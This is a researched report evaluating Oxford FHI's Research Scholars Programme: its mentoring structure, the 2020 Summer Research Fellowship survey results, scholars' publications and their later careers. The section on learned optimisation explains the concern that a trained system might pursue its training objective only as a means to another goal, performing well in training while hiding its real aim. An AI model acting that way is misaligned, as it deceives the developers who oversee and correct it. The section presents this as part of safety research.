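Advice concerns a person's plans, such as what to work on next, whether to do a PhD and how to recover from a bad month. Scholars could count on a lot of it. A scholar who worked 46 weeks a year would have met their adviser about 46 times in two years and their board up to eight times.

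A supervisor helps with a particular piece of research, for example by pointing out that a method will not work or that someone settled the question years ago. How much supervision scholars got depended on their choices. A scholar who took every project cycle and then a three-month major project would have had a supervisor for about 61 of 92 working weeks. One who skipped the cycles would have had a supervisor for only 13 to 26 weeks, unless they found one themselves.

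As university employees, scholars presumably had a line manager on paper, but the programme deliberately offered less line management (setting tasks and checking that they get done) than any other kind of support. FHI discouraged applicants who wanted detailed management. One scholar wrote that it had taken some experimentation to set up a management structure that worked for them, and another that it was partly up to scholars to structure their own working day.

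Cotton-Barratt justified dividing the work by arguing that mentoring consists of many small skills rather than two big ones, so people often learn more from several strong mentors who are good at different parts of it. The drawback is that nobody has to follow a question from beginning to end. An adviser hears about the plans, a supervisor sees six weeks of work and a board hears a summary each quarter, so a project could fail slowly without any of them being able to notice.

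Letting scholars choose their own boards also had a weakness, because people tend to pick reviewers who already like their work. But it is easier to admit that a project is going badly to a reviewer one has chosen than to someone who controls one's job. One scholar told Hadshar that their board had been really useful for personal growth, choosing projects and longer-term planning, and called the organisers hugely supportive. Another was grateful that people had encouraged them to take time to improve their physical and mental health, practise research skills and try mentoring. Nearly all of this praise is for advice, while the complaints are mostly about supervision and management.

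The programme also had few staff. In its first year, a director and a project manager looked after nine scholars. The Future of Humanity Institute then advertised for a coordinator, because the arrival of the second cohort and the institute's first doctoral scholarship holders in 2019 would more than double the number of junior researchers in the programme's care. The coordinator would handle schedules and retreats, manage the doctoral scholars and develop mentorship and research visit processes for larger numbers. This would have eased the administrative load but added little capacity to supervise research.

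Cotton-Barratt thought he was good at quickly understanding different projects and remembering why they mattered. He was often more effective when reacting to other people than when starting things himself, and he credited the project managers with taking over much of the programme. Their work had its own difficulties. In *Rose Hadshar*, a short profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Hadshar said she disliked the pressure of her job and the difficulty of getting good feedback loops. Like the scholars, she found it hard to tell whether her work was effective.

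### Too few specialists

Although FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, one philosopher on the programme sometimes felt academically isolated. This scholar was one of only a few philosophers there and would have liked a more academic environment, with more senior people who could give guidance on philosophy. A scholar with a different specialisation agreed, and expected the feeling to be common among people who came hoping to study a narrow area in depth. A third, who wrote software and organised projects, found their work rather separate from most of FHI's, but could not think of a group whose work would be much closer to theirs.

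The breadth FHI sought when choosing scholars made this likely. Ten people who differ in training and interests will include few who can check one another's work in detail. The choice of neglected problems made it worse. Cotton-Barratt told Times Higher Education that such problems lack ready-made supervisors. That can't explain the philosopher's complaint, since Oxford has plenty of senior philosophers, but FHI may have done too little to connect scholars with them.

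Some help was available outside FHI. The institute paid for research visits and offered to help arrange supervision and collaborations. Cotton-Barratt said that scholars could attend most Oxford lectures, though they would not receive academic credit and might not get a place in the accompanying classes. He also thought people learned specialist knowledge best from leading experts, most of whom worked outside effective altruism. A sense of which problems matter, he thought, was hard to learn properly outside that community. On this view, a scholar could get a sense of direction at FHI and gain expertise elsewhere, before or afterwards. This approach suits people who arrive with a PhD better than those with only a first degree.

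FHI offered scholarships for the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department, in a subject such as computer science, economics or international relations, and FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply for funding. The University of Oxford promised successful candidates full funding and office space at FHI. They would have had both a departmental supervisor and the company of FHI's researchers, but they had to commit to a thesis, which many research scholars were not ready to do.

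The organisers responded to complaints. In a podcast interview recorded in February 2020 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Owen Cotton-Barratt said he had encouraged scholars to treat the programme as partly their own and to propose changes (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*). He said he sometimes persuaded them that the existing arrangement made sense, but in a number of other cases he agreed that they needed more structure and made changes. He also acknowledged that a master's degree typically has more taught content, which FHI was not well set up to provide.

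The programme became more structured because its scholars asked for it, although FHI had picked them partly for their willingness to direct themselves. They might not have known what to ask for on their first day. The programme still relied on scholars to speak up, which may be harder for someone who is lost or embarrassed about slow progress.

### Learning from colleagues

Scholars met every week to share updates and every fortnight to discuss one another's work in progress. FHI organised occasional retreats on a research area or on general matters such as planning. Scholars also ran their own reading groups, discussions and workshops. They had lunch every day with people from three organisations that shared FHI's offices: the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement; the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studies how to do the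 most good; and the Forethought Foundation, which promoted academic work on the same question.

FHI said it expected more of the programme's value to come from this environment than from its formal structure. Several of the scholars who answered Hadshar would have agreed. One counted exposure to new project ideas and ways of thinking among the most valuable things. Another said that conversations at FHI produced ideas for projects and improved existing ones, and a third remembered the lunches especially fondly. Someone with corporate experience was struck by how openly people discussed their motives and states of mind.

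But when asked what they missed about earlier places of work or study, scholars wrote mostly about colleagues. Of the four answers Hadshar printed, two came from people who wanted more specialists around them. Another scholar missed working towards a common goal in a closely knit team, and the fourth missed larger teams and found Oxford a bit isolating. A scholar could have excellent conversations every day and still be the only person who cared whether their project got finished. Elsewhere in the collection, a scholar mentioned differences in age and research experience within the cohort, and said the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", its habit of judging actions by their results, took some getting used to.

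The environment was also more useful for judging whether a project mattered than for checking technical work. A lunch companion can quickly point out that a project would change nothing even if it succeeded, but is much less able to say whether an immunology paper is sound unless they are an immunologist. All three neighbouring organisations had close ties to effective altruism, so scholars met more people at lunch but did not encounter many different outlooks.

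The scholar who gave fewer talks than in an earlier job put this down to a lack of incentives to deal with the world outside FHI. Ordinary academics give talks and go to conferences partly because their next job depends on it. Scholars had a two-year salary and interesting colleagues, so they could put off talks and conferences. When Cotton-Barratt considered why the programme might turn out to have achieved nothing, one of his explanations was that normal academic pressures might be surprisingly good for motivation.

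The pandemic then shut the office. If it closed with the rest of the country in March 2020, the first cohort had spent about 17 of its 24 months there and the second only about six. FHI could continue its seminars and meetings with advisers by video, but shared lunches and chance conversations were much harder to replace. It promised the third cohort, due to start in April 2021, daily lunches once the office reopened.

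The closure therefore removed much of what FHI considered most valuable but left most of the formal structure in place. If FHI was right about their relative value, the second cohort had a considerably worse programme than the first. Comparing the two cohorts would have been a natural but rough test of this, since the pandemic also changed much else about their lives. Hadshar's collection can't settle the question either, because she published it about five months into the closure and didn't separate the answers by cohort. Some of the isolation it describes may also have come from lockdown.

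### The Summer Research Fellowship

In summer 2020 FHI added a second layer of training, in which scholars could mentor less experienced people. It took over the idea from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a similar fellowship and wanted to stop. A research scholar had co-directed that fellowship in 2018.

The Future of Humanity Institute planned to bring six to twelve fellows to Oxford for six weeks, according to its call for applicants, *FHI Summer Research Fellowship*. Each fellow would probably lead a project with help from a more experienced researcher on the scholars' programme, and produce an article or something similar. Eliana Lorch, a research scholar, ran the fellowship with Hadshar.

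The pandemic forced the organisers to hold the 2020 Summer Research Fellowship online, which also let them take more people. According to their own *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, they interviewed about 50 of the roughly 300 applicants and accepted 27, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance, five on macrostrategy, four on biosecurity, three on technical AI safety and two on policy.

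Twenty-four of the fellows had a formal mentor, whom they met about once a week. The 18 mentors came from FHI and five other organisations, including the AI company OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Teaching therefore depended less on research scholars than FHI had planned.

At the end, the organisers asked fellows to rate the parts of the programme. They counted "harmful" as −1, "neutral" as 0, "valuable" as 1 and "very valuable" as 2, and averaged the answers.

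| Part of the fellowship | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mentoring | 1.73 |
| Introductions, mainly to FHI researchers | 1.67 |
| Weekly one-to-one conversations with other fellows | 1.44 |
| One-to-one conversations with the organisers | 1.38 |
| FHI's regular talks and seminars | 1.29 |
| Talks arranged for the fellows | 1.08 |
| Small groups that met weekly to check on progress | 0.81 |
| A default online office | 0.06 |

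These scores cast some doubt on the distinction FHI drew between environment and structure. Mentoring, which is plainly structure, scored highest. Meeting FHI's researchers came second. FHI would have called that environment, but Hadshar had to arrange about 80 of the introductions by hand. In both cases, fellows valued one-to-one contact above group events. The attempt to reproduce an office online failed almost completely, and even got in the way of fellows who were trying to organise something better. The fellowship's Slack workspace, a set of shared chat channels, was good for coordination, but fellows never used it much to discuss research.

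Eight fellows said a mentor who knew more about their subject might have supported them better, and four wanted more accountability, management or structure. Research scholars had made the same complaints. Yet most of the eight were very happy with their mentor, and the organisers concluded that expertise was nice to have but not essential. That seems reasonable for six weeks, when a beginner mostly needs help narrowing a question and finding the right people. It is less convincing for a two-year post, which is long enough for someone to reach the point where only a specialist can spot their mistakes.

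Fellows gave the fellowship an average of 8.58 out of 10 when comparing it with what they would have done otherwise. One gave it a 5, which the organisers treated as no better than the alternative, and everyone else scored it higher. However, the alternative was a summer during a pandemic, when many other plans had collapsed. The organisers also admitted that they had not considered how to encourage criticism, for instance by allowing anonymous answers, so they expected their evaluation to be too favourable.

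The fellowship was cheap but took a lot of time to run. FHI planned to pay each fellow £750, or £20,250 in total if nobody needed extra help, which is less than a senior scholar's annual salary. The organisers guessed that together they had spent about 280 hours on it and the mentors about 170. The organisers' estimates for interviews with researchers, administration, reviewing applications and feedback on plans bring the total to 700 to 760 hours, or roughly 27 per fellow.

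Finding mentors proved easier than they had expected. Besides the 18 who took part, they had contacted at least ten others who they thought would have mentored a fellow working on the right topic. Cotton-Barratt could still be right that the research community was short of mentors, because the 18 gave only 170 hours in total, or about nine and a half hours each. Many researchers who will give up nine hours in a summer would not take responsibility for someone's development over two years, as a research scholar needed.

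Fifteen fellows reported difficulties with their mental health, and the organisers judged three of these cases significant. Four thought the fellowship had contributed, two of them because its commitments were open-ended and it was unclear what would count as success. Thirteen said it had supported them, mostly through conversations. The organisers recommended that their successors tell people before the start that several different results would count as success, and think harder about impostor syndrome. One fellow complained of too much of an "in" culture around effective altruism and rationality, and another sometimes felt unwelcome in conversations that assumed a background they lacked.

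The clearest benefit was new contacts. Before the summer, the median fellow knew five people with more experience of long-term questions whom they felt comfortable asking for advice, and the fellowship added six more. One fellow found a paid research job with their mentor, and two worked on a paper about vaccine development that they later published with a collaborator. Two became less enthusiastic about a research career, which may have saved them years.

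The organisers judged the fellowship clearly worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success. They saw proportionally fewer obvious successes than after the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 fellowship, which had 11 people, and suggested that the larger number of fellows, the lack of an office or luck might explain the difference. They planned to survey fellows again after six months, when more effects might be visible.

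The mentors found the training modestly useful, giving an average of 3.5 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned a lot about mentoring. Three became more inclined to mentor again. Lorch and Hadshar thought they had learned a great deal themselves. Hadshar would otherwise have spent the time improving the culture and structure of the scholars' programme, but she thought the fellowship was a better use of it. On a later web page, *Summer Research Fellowship*, the Future of Humanity Institute still described the programme's researchers as the mentors, but said it would not take applications in 2021.

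## What scholars produced during the programme

On its page for applicants, the Future of Humanity Institute listed work by research scholars that it was proud of: 15 pieces of writing, eight teaching programmes, two online forecasting projects and several cases of advice to governments. It said the list was deliberately incomplete and that it had chosen entries partly to illustrate different kinds of success. Scholars also did a significant amount of non-public work. The list shows what the institute regarded as success, but not how much a typical scholar produced.

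Five of the 15 pieces appeared in academic journals. The rest were two preprints, four blog or forum posts, a technical report, a working paper, a magazine article and a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. Nine deal with AI and five with infectious disease or biological weapons, including one paper that covers both. The other two are about moral uncertainty and human extinction.

FHI even left out some of its own reports. One was a 2020 proposal for a national institute for biological security in Britain, which is in FHI's *Archived Papers*. Cassidy Nelson, a scholar until that autumn, wrote it with Gregory Lewis of FHI.

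### Who the scholars were

FHI said that research scholars had co-authored the 15 pieces but did not mark which authors were scholars. Five pieces have a single author, who must therefore have been a scholar. Lukas Finnveden wrote two of these, and Jennifer Lin, Ondrej Bajgar and Nelson wrote one each.

The Future of Humanity Institute named Nelson, Bajgar, Carina Prunkl, Chris van Merwijk and Max Daniel in its notice about departing scholars. This identifies a scholar on seven of the ten co-authored pieces, all from 2019 or 2020. For the other three, one each on moral uncertainty, early warnings about AI, and COVID-19, the scholar's identity is inferred from other information about the authors. FHI did not say what any scholar contributed to a joint work.

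### The goals of trained systems

Van Merwijk and four colleagues wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a theoretical paper on AI safety. They asked what would happen if training produced a system with a goal of its own.

Developers choose a measure of success for a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until it does well by that measure, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Hubinger and colleagues called this measure the base objective. They called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for the ones that score best on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer searched for a way to do this.

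Training might produce a network that searches in this way, which the authors called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"). The objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective. Training settles on whatever mesa-objective happens to produce good results, without a programmer choosing it.

The authors illustrated the danger with a system that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives it 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gave 1 point for reaching anything red would produce the same score in every training maze, so the scores wouldn't show which objective the system had learned. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system might head for either. If it went for the red objects, it would still navigate well, but towards the wrong things.

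Hubinger and colleagues used this to separate two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making sure that a mesa-optimiser's objective matches the base objective. They were especially concerned about a system that understood the base objective and pursued it only as a means to some other goal, because it would do well in training without sharing the base objective.

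The argument shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how often it happens. The authors compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose to have no children. They warned that this analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admitted it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for having one.

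The paper predates today's AI systems, but researchers still use its terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment". Many now set aside the question of whether a system searches internally and study how its goals can fail to carry over to new situations.

FHI can claim only part of the credit, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, supported the research. Sandberg reproduces a photograph from January 2018 of two of the other authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's offices. The first scholars arrived nine months later, so FHI was already bringing together people who worked on such questions.

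### Which COVID-19 measures worked

The most prominent publication on FHI's list is *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, a study of 41 countries that Jan Brauner and 18 colleagues published in *Science*. The list gives the title of an earlier version.

They collected the dates on which countries introduced and lifted measures between January and the end of May 2020, along with daily counts of cases and deaths. They wanted to know how much each measure reduced R, the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

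Governments often introduced several measures within days of one another, so one country's figures aren't enough to tell which of them worked. But countries introduced measures in different orders and at different times. The researchers built a statistical model in which each measure multiplies R by some factor, allowing for the delay between an infection and a positive test or a death. They then estimated the factors that best fit the figures from all the countries together.

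| Measure | Estimated reduction in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people or fewer | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Closing most non-essential face-to-face businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Ordering people to stay at home, on top of the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The effects multiply. If R starts at 3, limiting gatherings and closing schools and universities bring it to 3 × 0.58 × 0.62, or about 1.1, so the epidemic still grows slowly. Closing most businesses as well brings it to about 0.8. This suggested that many governments could have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home.

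The intervals are wide, and two of them include no effect. Governments tended to close schools and universities at nearly the same time, so it is unclear from the study which closure mattered more. The estimates are for the first months of the pandemic, when people were also changing their behaviour out of fear.

Sandberg calls the study one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*. He may have meant attention in the news and on social media. A top-ten rank in citations by other researchers is hard to believe, because the paper was about three years old when he wrote and the journal has published major discoveries since the nineteenth century.

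He also credits the study to FHI's biological risk team, but the page for applicants describes it as scholars' work. The scholar was probably Jan Kulveit, who is listed last of the 19 authors, a position that often goes to whoever supervised the research. In his Asterisk magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Tom Ough reports that Kulveit worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave.

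That project was EpidemicForecasting.org, which also appears among the scholars' highlights. It combined epidemic models with human forecasts, and FHI said the project advised governments and non-governmental organisations. Sandberg adds that it gave officials from several governments tailored analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. Ough's reporting supports the claim about who led the project, but the user figure comes only from FHI. The project did not expand as Kulveit had hoped, because the university could not easily accept the money on offer.

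### A parliament of moral theories

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) is about how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. Ord was a senior researcher at FHI, so Newberry must have been the scholar.

A simple answer is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true, but then a theory with a 40% chance of being right can have no influence. Another is to weight each theory's verdict by its probability, as a gambler does with possible winnings. This requires a common scale for theories that may value completely different things. For example, we would have to decide how much happiness is as important as keeping a promise.

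Newberry and Ord suggest that a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to theory A, on which only total wellbeing matters, and 40% to theory B, on which keeping promises matters most. They have to decide whether to break a promise for a small gain in wellbeing, and which of two charities to support. The invented numbers below show how much is at stake in each decision under each theory.

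| | Decision about the promise | Decision about the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A (60 delegates) | 1 | 10 |
| Theory B (40 delegates) | 10 | 1 |

Under majority rule, A's delegates would win both votes and have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore consider proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Without a deal, A can expect 0.6 × (1 + 10) = 6.6 points and B 0.4 × (10 + 1) = 4.4.

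But they can do better by trading votes. If everyone votes to keep the promise and to support A's preferred charity, each theory gets 10 points. So the person keeps the promise and gives to the charity that does the most for wellbeing. Nobody has to compare A's points with B's, because each delegate only needs to know what matters most to their own theory.

The result depends on how the parliament works. If the charity were the only decision on the agenda, B's delegates would have nothing to trade. A theory doesn't get extra delegates because it implies that the stakes are enormous. This appeals to people who worry about fanatical theories, though anyone who thinks higher stakes should count for more will see it as a flaw.

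Bostrom had described the idea in 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began at FHI, as something he was working on with Ord. As a scholar, Newberry later helped to turn it into a full proposal.

### Warning signs of progress in AI

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to notice that AI is approaching a major change. Cremer was presumably the programme's scholar, because she listed both FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as affiliations, while Whittlestone listed only the Cambridge centre.

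An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), sets out the two steps of the method. Researchers first ask experts which milestones lie between current AI and some important outcome. The experts then draw a map together, with arrows from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone that underpins several others is a "canary", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

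For example, suppose experts think better long-term memory would help AI systems plan over months, manage projects and learn from their mistakes, but that better translation would lead to nothing else on the map. Memory would then have three outgoing arrows and translation none, so anyone who wants early warning should watch for progress in memory. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with harm from language models and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

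The method doesn't require anyone to predict a date, which helps when experts disagree by decades. It also lets people outside AI companies help decide what to watch for. But it depends on the experts' map being right. AI might reach the outcome by a route none of them thought of, or pass several milestones so quickly that the canary gives almost no warning.

FHI said that the work won a best paper prize at a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI. In the acknowledgements of *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone thank people who attended the workshop for recognising its potential, which fits FHI's account. *Artificial Canaries* reappeared as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), so it still interested specialists three years later, though the reprint is not evidence that any government used the method.

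### Who might cause a biological disaster

In 2020, Nelson and Anders Sandberg wrote *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*, a paper about which attackers are most dangerous. Many people have limited skills and resources, and only a few organisations have a great deal of both, so it isn't obvious which group is more likely to carry out an attack.

Sandberg and Nelson treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. More powerful attackers have a better chance at each step. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 weak attackers, who succeed at each step 20% of the time, and ten strong ones, who succeed 80% of the time. It shows the expected number of successful attacks from each group if every attacker tries once.

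| Number of steps | Weak attackers | Strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 1.7 |

With eight steps, almost all the danger comes from the ten strong attackers, but with two steps, the weak attackers are more dangerous because there are so many of them. Sandberg and Nelson reached the same conclusion with a more realistic range of abilities. When an attack takes many steps, the culprit is likely to be powerful, but if technology removes steps, weaker attackers can become the more likely culprits. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most, so it is especially important that nobody can bypass it.

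The model can't give the probability of an attack, because that depends on how many people would try. But it shows why a technology that makes one step unnecessary may matter more than its inventors expect.

Sandberg is listed before Nelson, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that he did more of the work. But Nelson also wrote a magazine article on engineered pathogens on her own, and was the first of 15 authors of the submission to Parliament about the British government's approach to infectious diseases and biological weapons.

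### Software, teaching and advice

Foretold.io, the other forecasting project on FHI's list, was a free, open-source platform created by Ozzie Gooen, who left the programme in autumn 2020. It let people enter a full probability distribution, whereas many forecasting sites ask for a single probability, such as a 70% chance that an event will happen. Someone predicting a country's economic growth could show that they thought 2% most likely, 4% possible and 10% extremely unlikely. FHI did not say how many people used the platform.

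Scholars also ran or helped to run teaching programmes on very different subjects:

- The European Summer Program in Rationality taught reasoning and decision-making to teenagers.
- The Human-aligned AI Summer School introduced people to technical AI safety.
- The Adjoint School taught applied category theory, a branch of mathematics.
- A seminar series for a student society in Oxford covered AI ethics and society.

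FHI said some of the programmes attracted independent funding, which suggests that outside funders thought them worthwhile. It did not report what students learned or what they did afterwards.

There is also some doubt about which teaching belongs to the programme. The scholar who told Hadshar about co-directing the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2018 fellowship thought the programme had made it possible, but the first scholars did not start until that October. FHI lists scholars as running the 2019 fellowship, so either the scholar misremembered the year or the example predates the programme.

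The claims about governments are harder to check. FHI said that scholars advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national strategy for AI. Hadshar had named the same three governments in August 2020, but she managed the programme, so her account is not independent. Neither she nor FHI said which officials received the advice, what it was or whether anyone acted on it.

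This is no reason to doubt the claims, since governments rarely thank junior researchers in public. FHI also mentioned an invitation to speak to the Mexican Senate, and Sandberg lists Nelson among the FHI staff invited to present to Britain's Parliament. But an invitation to speak is much weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy, and FHI did not claim that scholars had changed any policy.

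### The truthfulness benchmark

Ough also credits scholars with an achievement that is not on FHI's list. He writes that Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at FHI, worked with two research scholars to help create a benchmark of AI truthfulness that major developers still use. He evidently means *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021).

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it contains nothing false. A system that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the researchers also measured how informative the answers were.

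The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful.

Lin and colleagues thought larger models were better at imitating human writing, including its mistakes. To test this, they turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing a few words in each. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. The scores are for models from 2021 and are weak evidence about current ones.

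The authorship doesn't match Ough's account. Evans's two co-authors were Stephanie Lin, who gave her affiliation as the University of Oxford, and Jacob Hilton, who gave his as OpenAI. Lin may well have been a research scholar, but the paper doesn't mention the programme. The Jennifer Lin on FHI's list is a different person, and Stephanie Lin's absence from it doesn't show that she wasn't a scholar, because FHI had probably stopped updating the list by the time the benchmark appeared in September 2021.

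Ough may have been thinking partly of a companion paper from the following month. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) discussed how to develop and govern AI that does not lie. Six of its eight authors gave FHI as their affiliation, including Finnveden, who had been sole author of two pieces on FHI's list. Finnveden and Adam Bales shared equal credit as third and fourth authors. A second scholar may also have helped with the benchmark without becoming an author. One scholar's involvement is plausible, but the names on the benchmark paper do not support two.

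### Breadth and senior co-authors

FHI's list covers an unusual range of subjects for fewer than 30 people, but individual scholars' work was much narrower. Nelson's four pieces are all about biological risk, although one connects it with AI. Prunkl's two are about AI policy and ethics, and Finnveden's two are about technical questions in AI. Most of the breadth seems to have come from hiring people with different interests rather than from each scholar publishing in several fields. Scholars may have explored other subjects too, since a list of finished work leaves out any they tried and abandoned.

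At least four of the ten co-authored pieces had an established FHI researcher among their authors. Ord worked with Newberry, and Sandberg with Nelson. Allan Dafoe, the head of FHI's AI governance team, worked with Prunkl and five others on a guide to writing about the social impact of AI research. Cotton-Barratt, who directed the programme, wrote with Daniel and Sandberg about preventing human extinction. Whittlestone, from Cambridge, worked with both Cremer and Prunkl.

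All five journal articles had more than one author. The five pieces that scholars wrote alone were three forum posts, a working paper and a magazine article. Scientists normally publish together, and a forum post is a sensible way to share an idea after a short project, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that scholars depended on their co-authors. Writing with a senior colleague gave scholars the close, expert criticism that some of them had missed elsewhere in the programme.

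FHI had set out to teach people to choose valuable projects, but a joint paper rarely shows who chose the question. Newberry's report developed an idea that two of FHI's senior researchers had been discussing for more than a decade. The solo forum posts are less prestigious than the article in *Science*, but they may be better evidence of what scholars themselves chose to work on.

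## Where the scholars went and how much the programme can be credited

When the first research scholars left in autumn 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published a notice about what they would do next. Eight of the ten were happy for FHI to describe their plans, and the other two did not want to make theirs public yet.

Only nine scholars had started in October 2018. The simplest explanation for the tenth is that someone from the 2019 cohort left after about a year, which FHI allowed.

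Ashwin Acharya may have been that person. He worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for one summer before he became a research analyst, according to *Ashwin Acharya*, his biography on the center's website. The center opened in January 2019, so this was almost certainly the summer of 2019. He may have joined FHI straight afterwards, or he may have started there in 2018 and spent that summer away from Oxford. FHI paid for research visits, and CSET was one of the places scholars went.

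### The eight public destinations

The table gives the eight scholars' plans in 2020 and the later posts of three of them. A dash does not mean that the scholar left the field.

| Scholar | Next step in 2020 | Kind of work | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst, CSET | AI governance | RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; AI policy researcher in 2025 |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow, Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Academic philosophy | Assistant professor, Utrecht University; at Inria in 2026 |
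| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology research team | Biosecurity | Head of biosecurity policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher, FHI's AI safety team | Technical AI safety | – |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme, FHI | Running a programme | – |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Running an organisation | – |
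| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a doctoral place in autonomous intelligent machines, Oxford | Further study | – |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's degree in economics, London School of Economics | Further study | – |

Of the eight scholars, one each went into AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity and academic philosophy. Two went on to run something, and two chose further study. None went into grant-making, although FHI had named it as a career the programme would be useful for.

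These labels are rough. Prunkl's philosophy was about AI, and Bajgar's doctorate was to be on the technical side of AI, funded by a British research council and the AI company DeepMind. If the eight are sorted by subject instead, half were working on AI.

FHI hoped that many scholars would go on to careers in or close to its own research areas. At least seven of the eight did so at first. (Tierney may have done too, since economics is a common route into policy, but the title of a degree isn't enough to tell.)

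Three of the seven took jobs at FHI. FHI had created the programme partly because it struggled to find suitable people, so it presumably saw these appointments as a success. But they are weaker evidence that the scholars impressed anyone else, because FHI was hiring people it had selected and trained. The other four needed the approval of an outside employer, funder or university. Gooen, for example, won $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

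Four of the eight were also working towards a degree or about to start one. Acharya planned a part-time master's in security studies alongside his job, and Nelson was finishing a doctorate in Oxford's mathematical ecology group. Scholars evidently still needed formal qualifications after two years at FHI. But Bajgar's plans fit Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that someone could join the programme before doing a doctorate.

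### Three later careers

Acharya was still working on AI governance five years later. His author page on AI Frontiers, a website that publishes essays about AI, describes him as an AI policy researcher and lists the think tank RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy among the places he has worked. In August 2025 the site published an article he wrote with Oscar Delaney about advanced AI systems that companies keep inside their own laboratories. They saw these systems as both a great advantage for the United States and a serious, overlooked weakness.

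Prunkl stayed in academia. After her fellowship at Oxford she became an assistant professor of the ethics of technology and worked on algorithmic fairness and human autonomy, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. By February 2026 she was at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. She was one of two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on risks from advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the report's advisory panel, so governments are more likely to read it than an ordinary academic paper.

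Nelson moved from FHI's biosecurity team into British policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, announced in *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* that she would lead its main biosecurity recommendations and try to get biological threats more attention in government.

All three stayed close to the subject of their first post. Nelson was continuing an earlier career, whereas Prunkl had trained in physics and the philosophy of physics. She is the clearest case of a scholar who changed subject around the time of the programme and did not change back.

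### The scholars outside the notice

The eight people in the notice are only 42% of the 19 scholars in the first two cohorts. Of the other 11, two kept their plans private, and most of the remaining nine still had about a year left on their contracts.

The number of the 19 who went on to work in FHI's fields could be anywhere from seven (37%), if none of the other 11 did, to 18 (95%), if all of them did. Seven out of eight would be a fair estimate for the whole group only if the people in the notice were typical of it.

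There is reason to think they were not, because people with impressive jobs to announce have more incentive to share their news than people who are still looking. The problem gets worse over time. A think tank announces its new head of biosecurity policy, and a university gives each professor a page, but nobody publishes a notice when a former scholar joins a bank or leaves work to look after a parent. Any list of alumni compiled from public biographies will therefore overrepresent people who stayed in research and policy.

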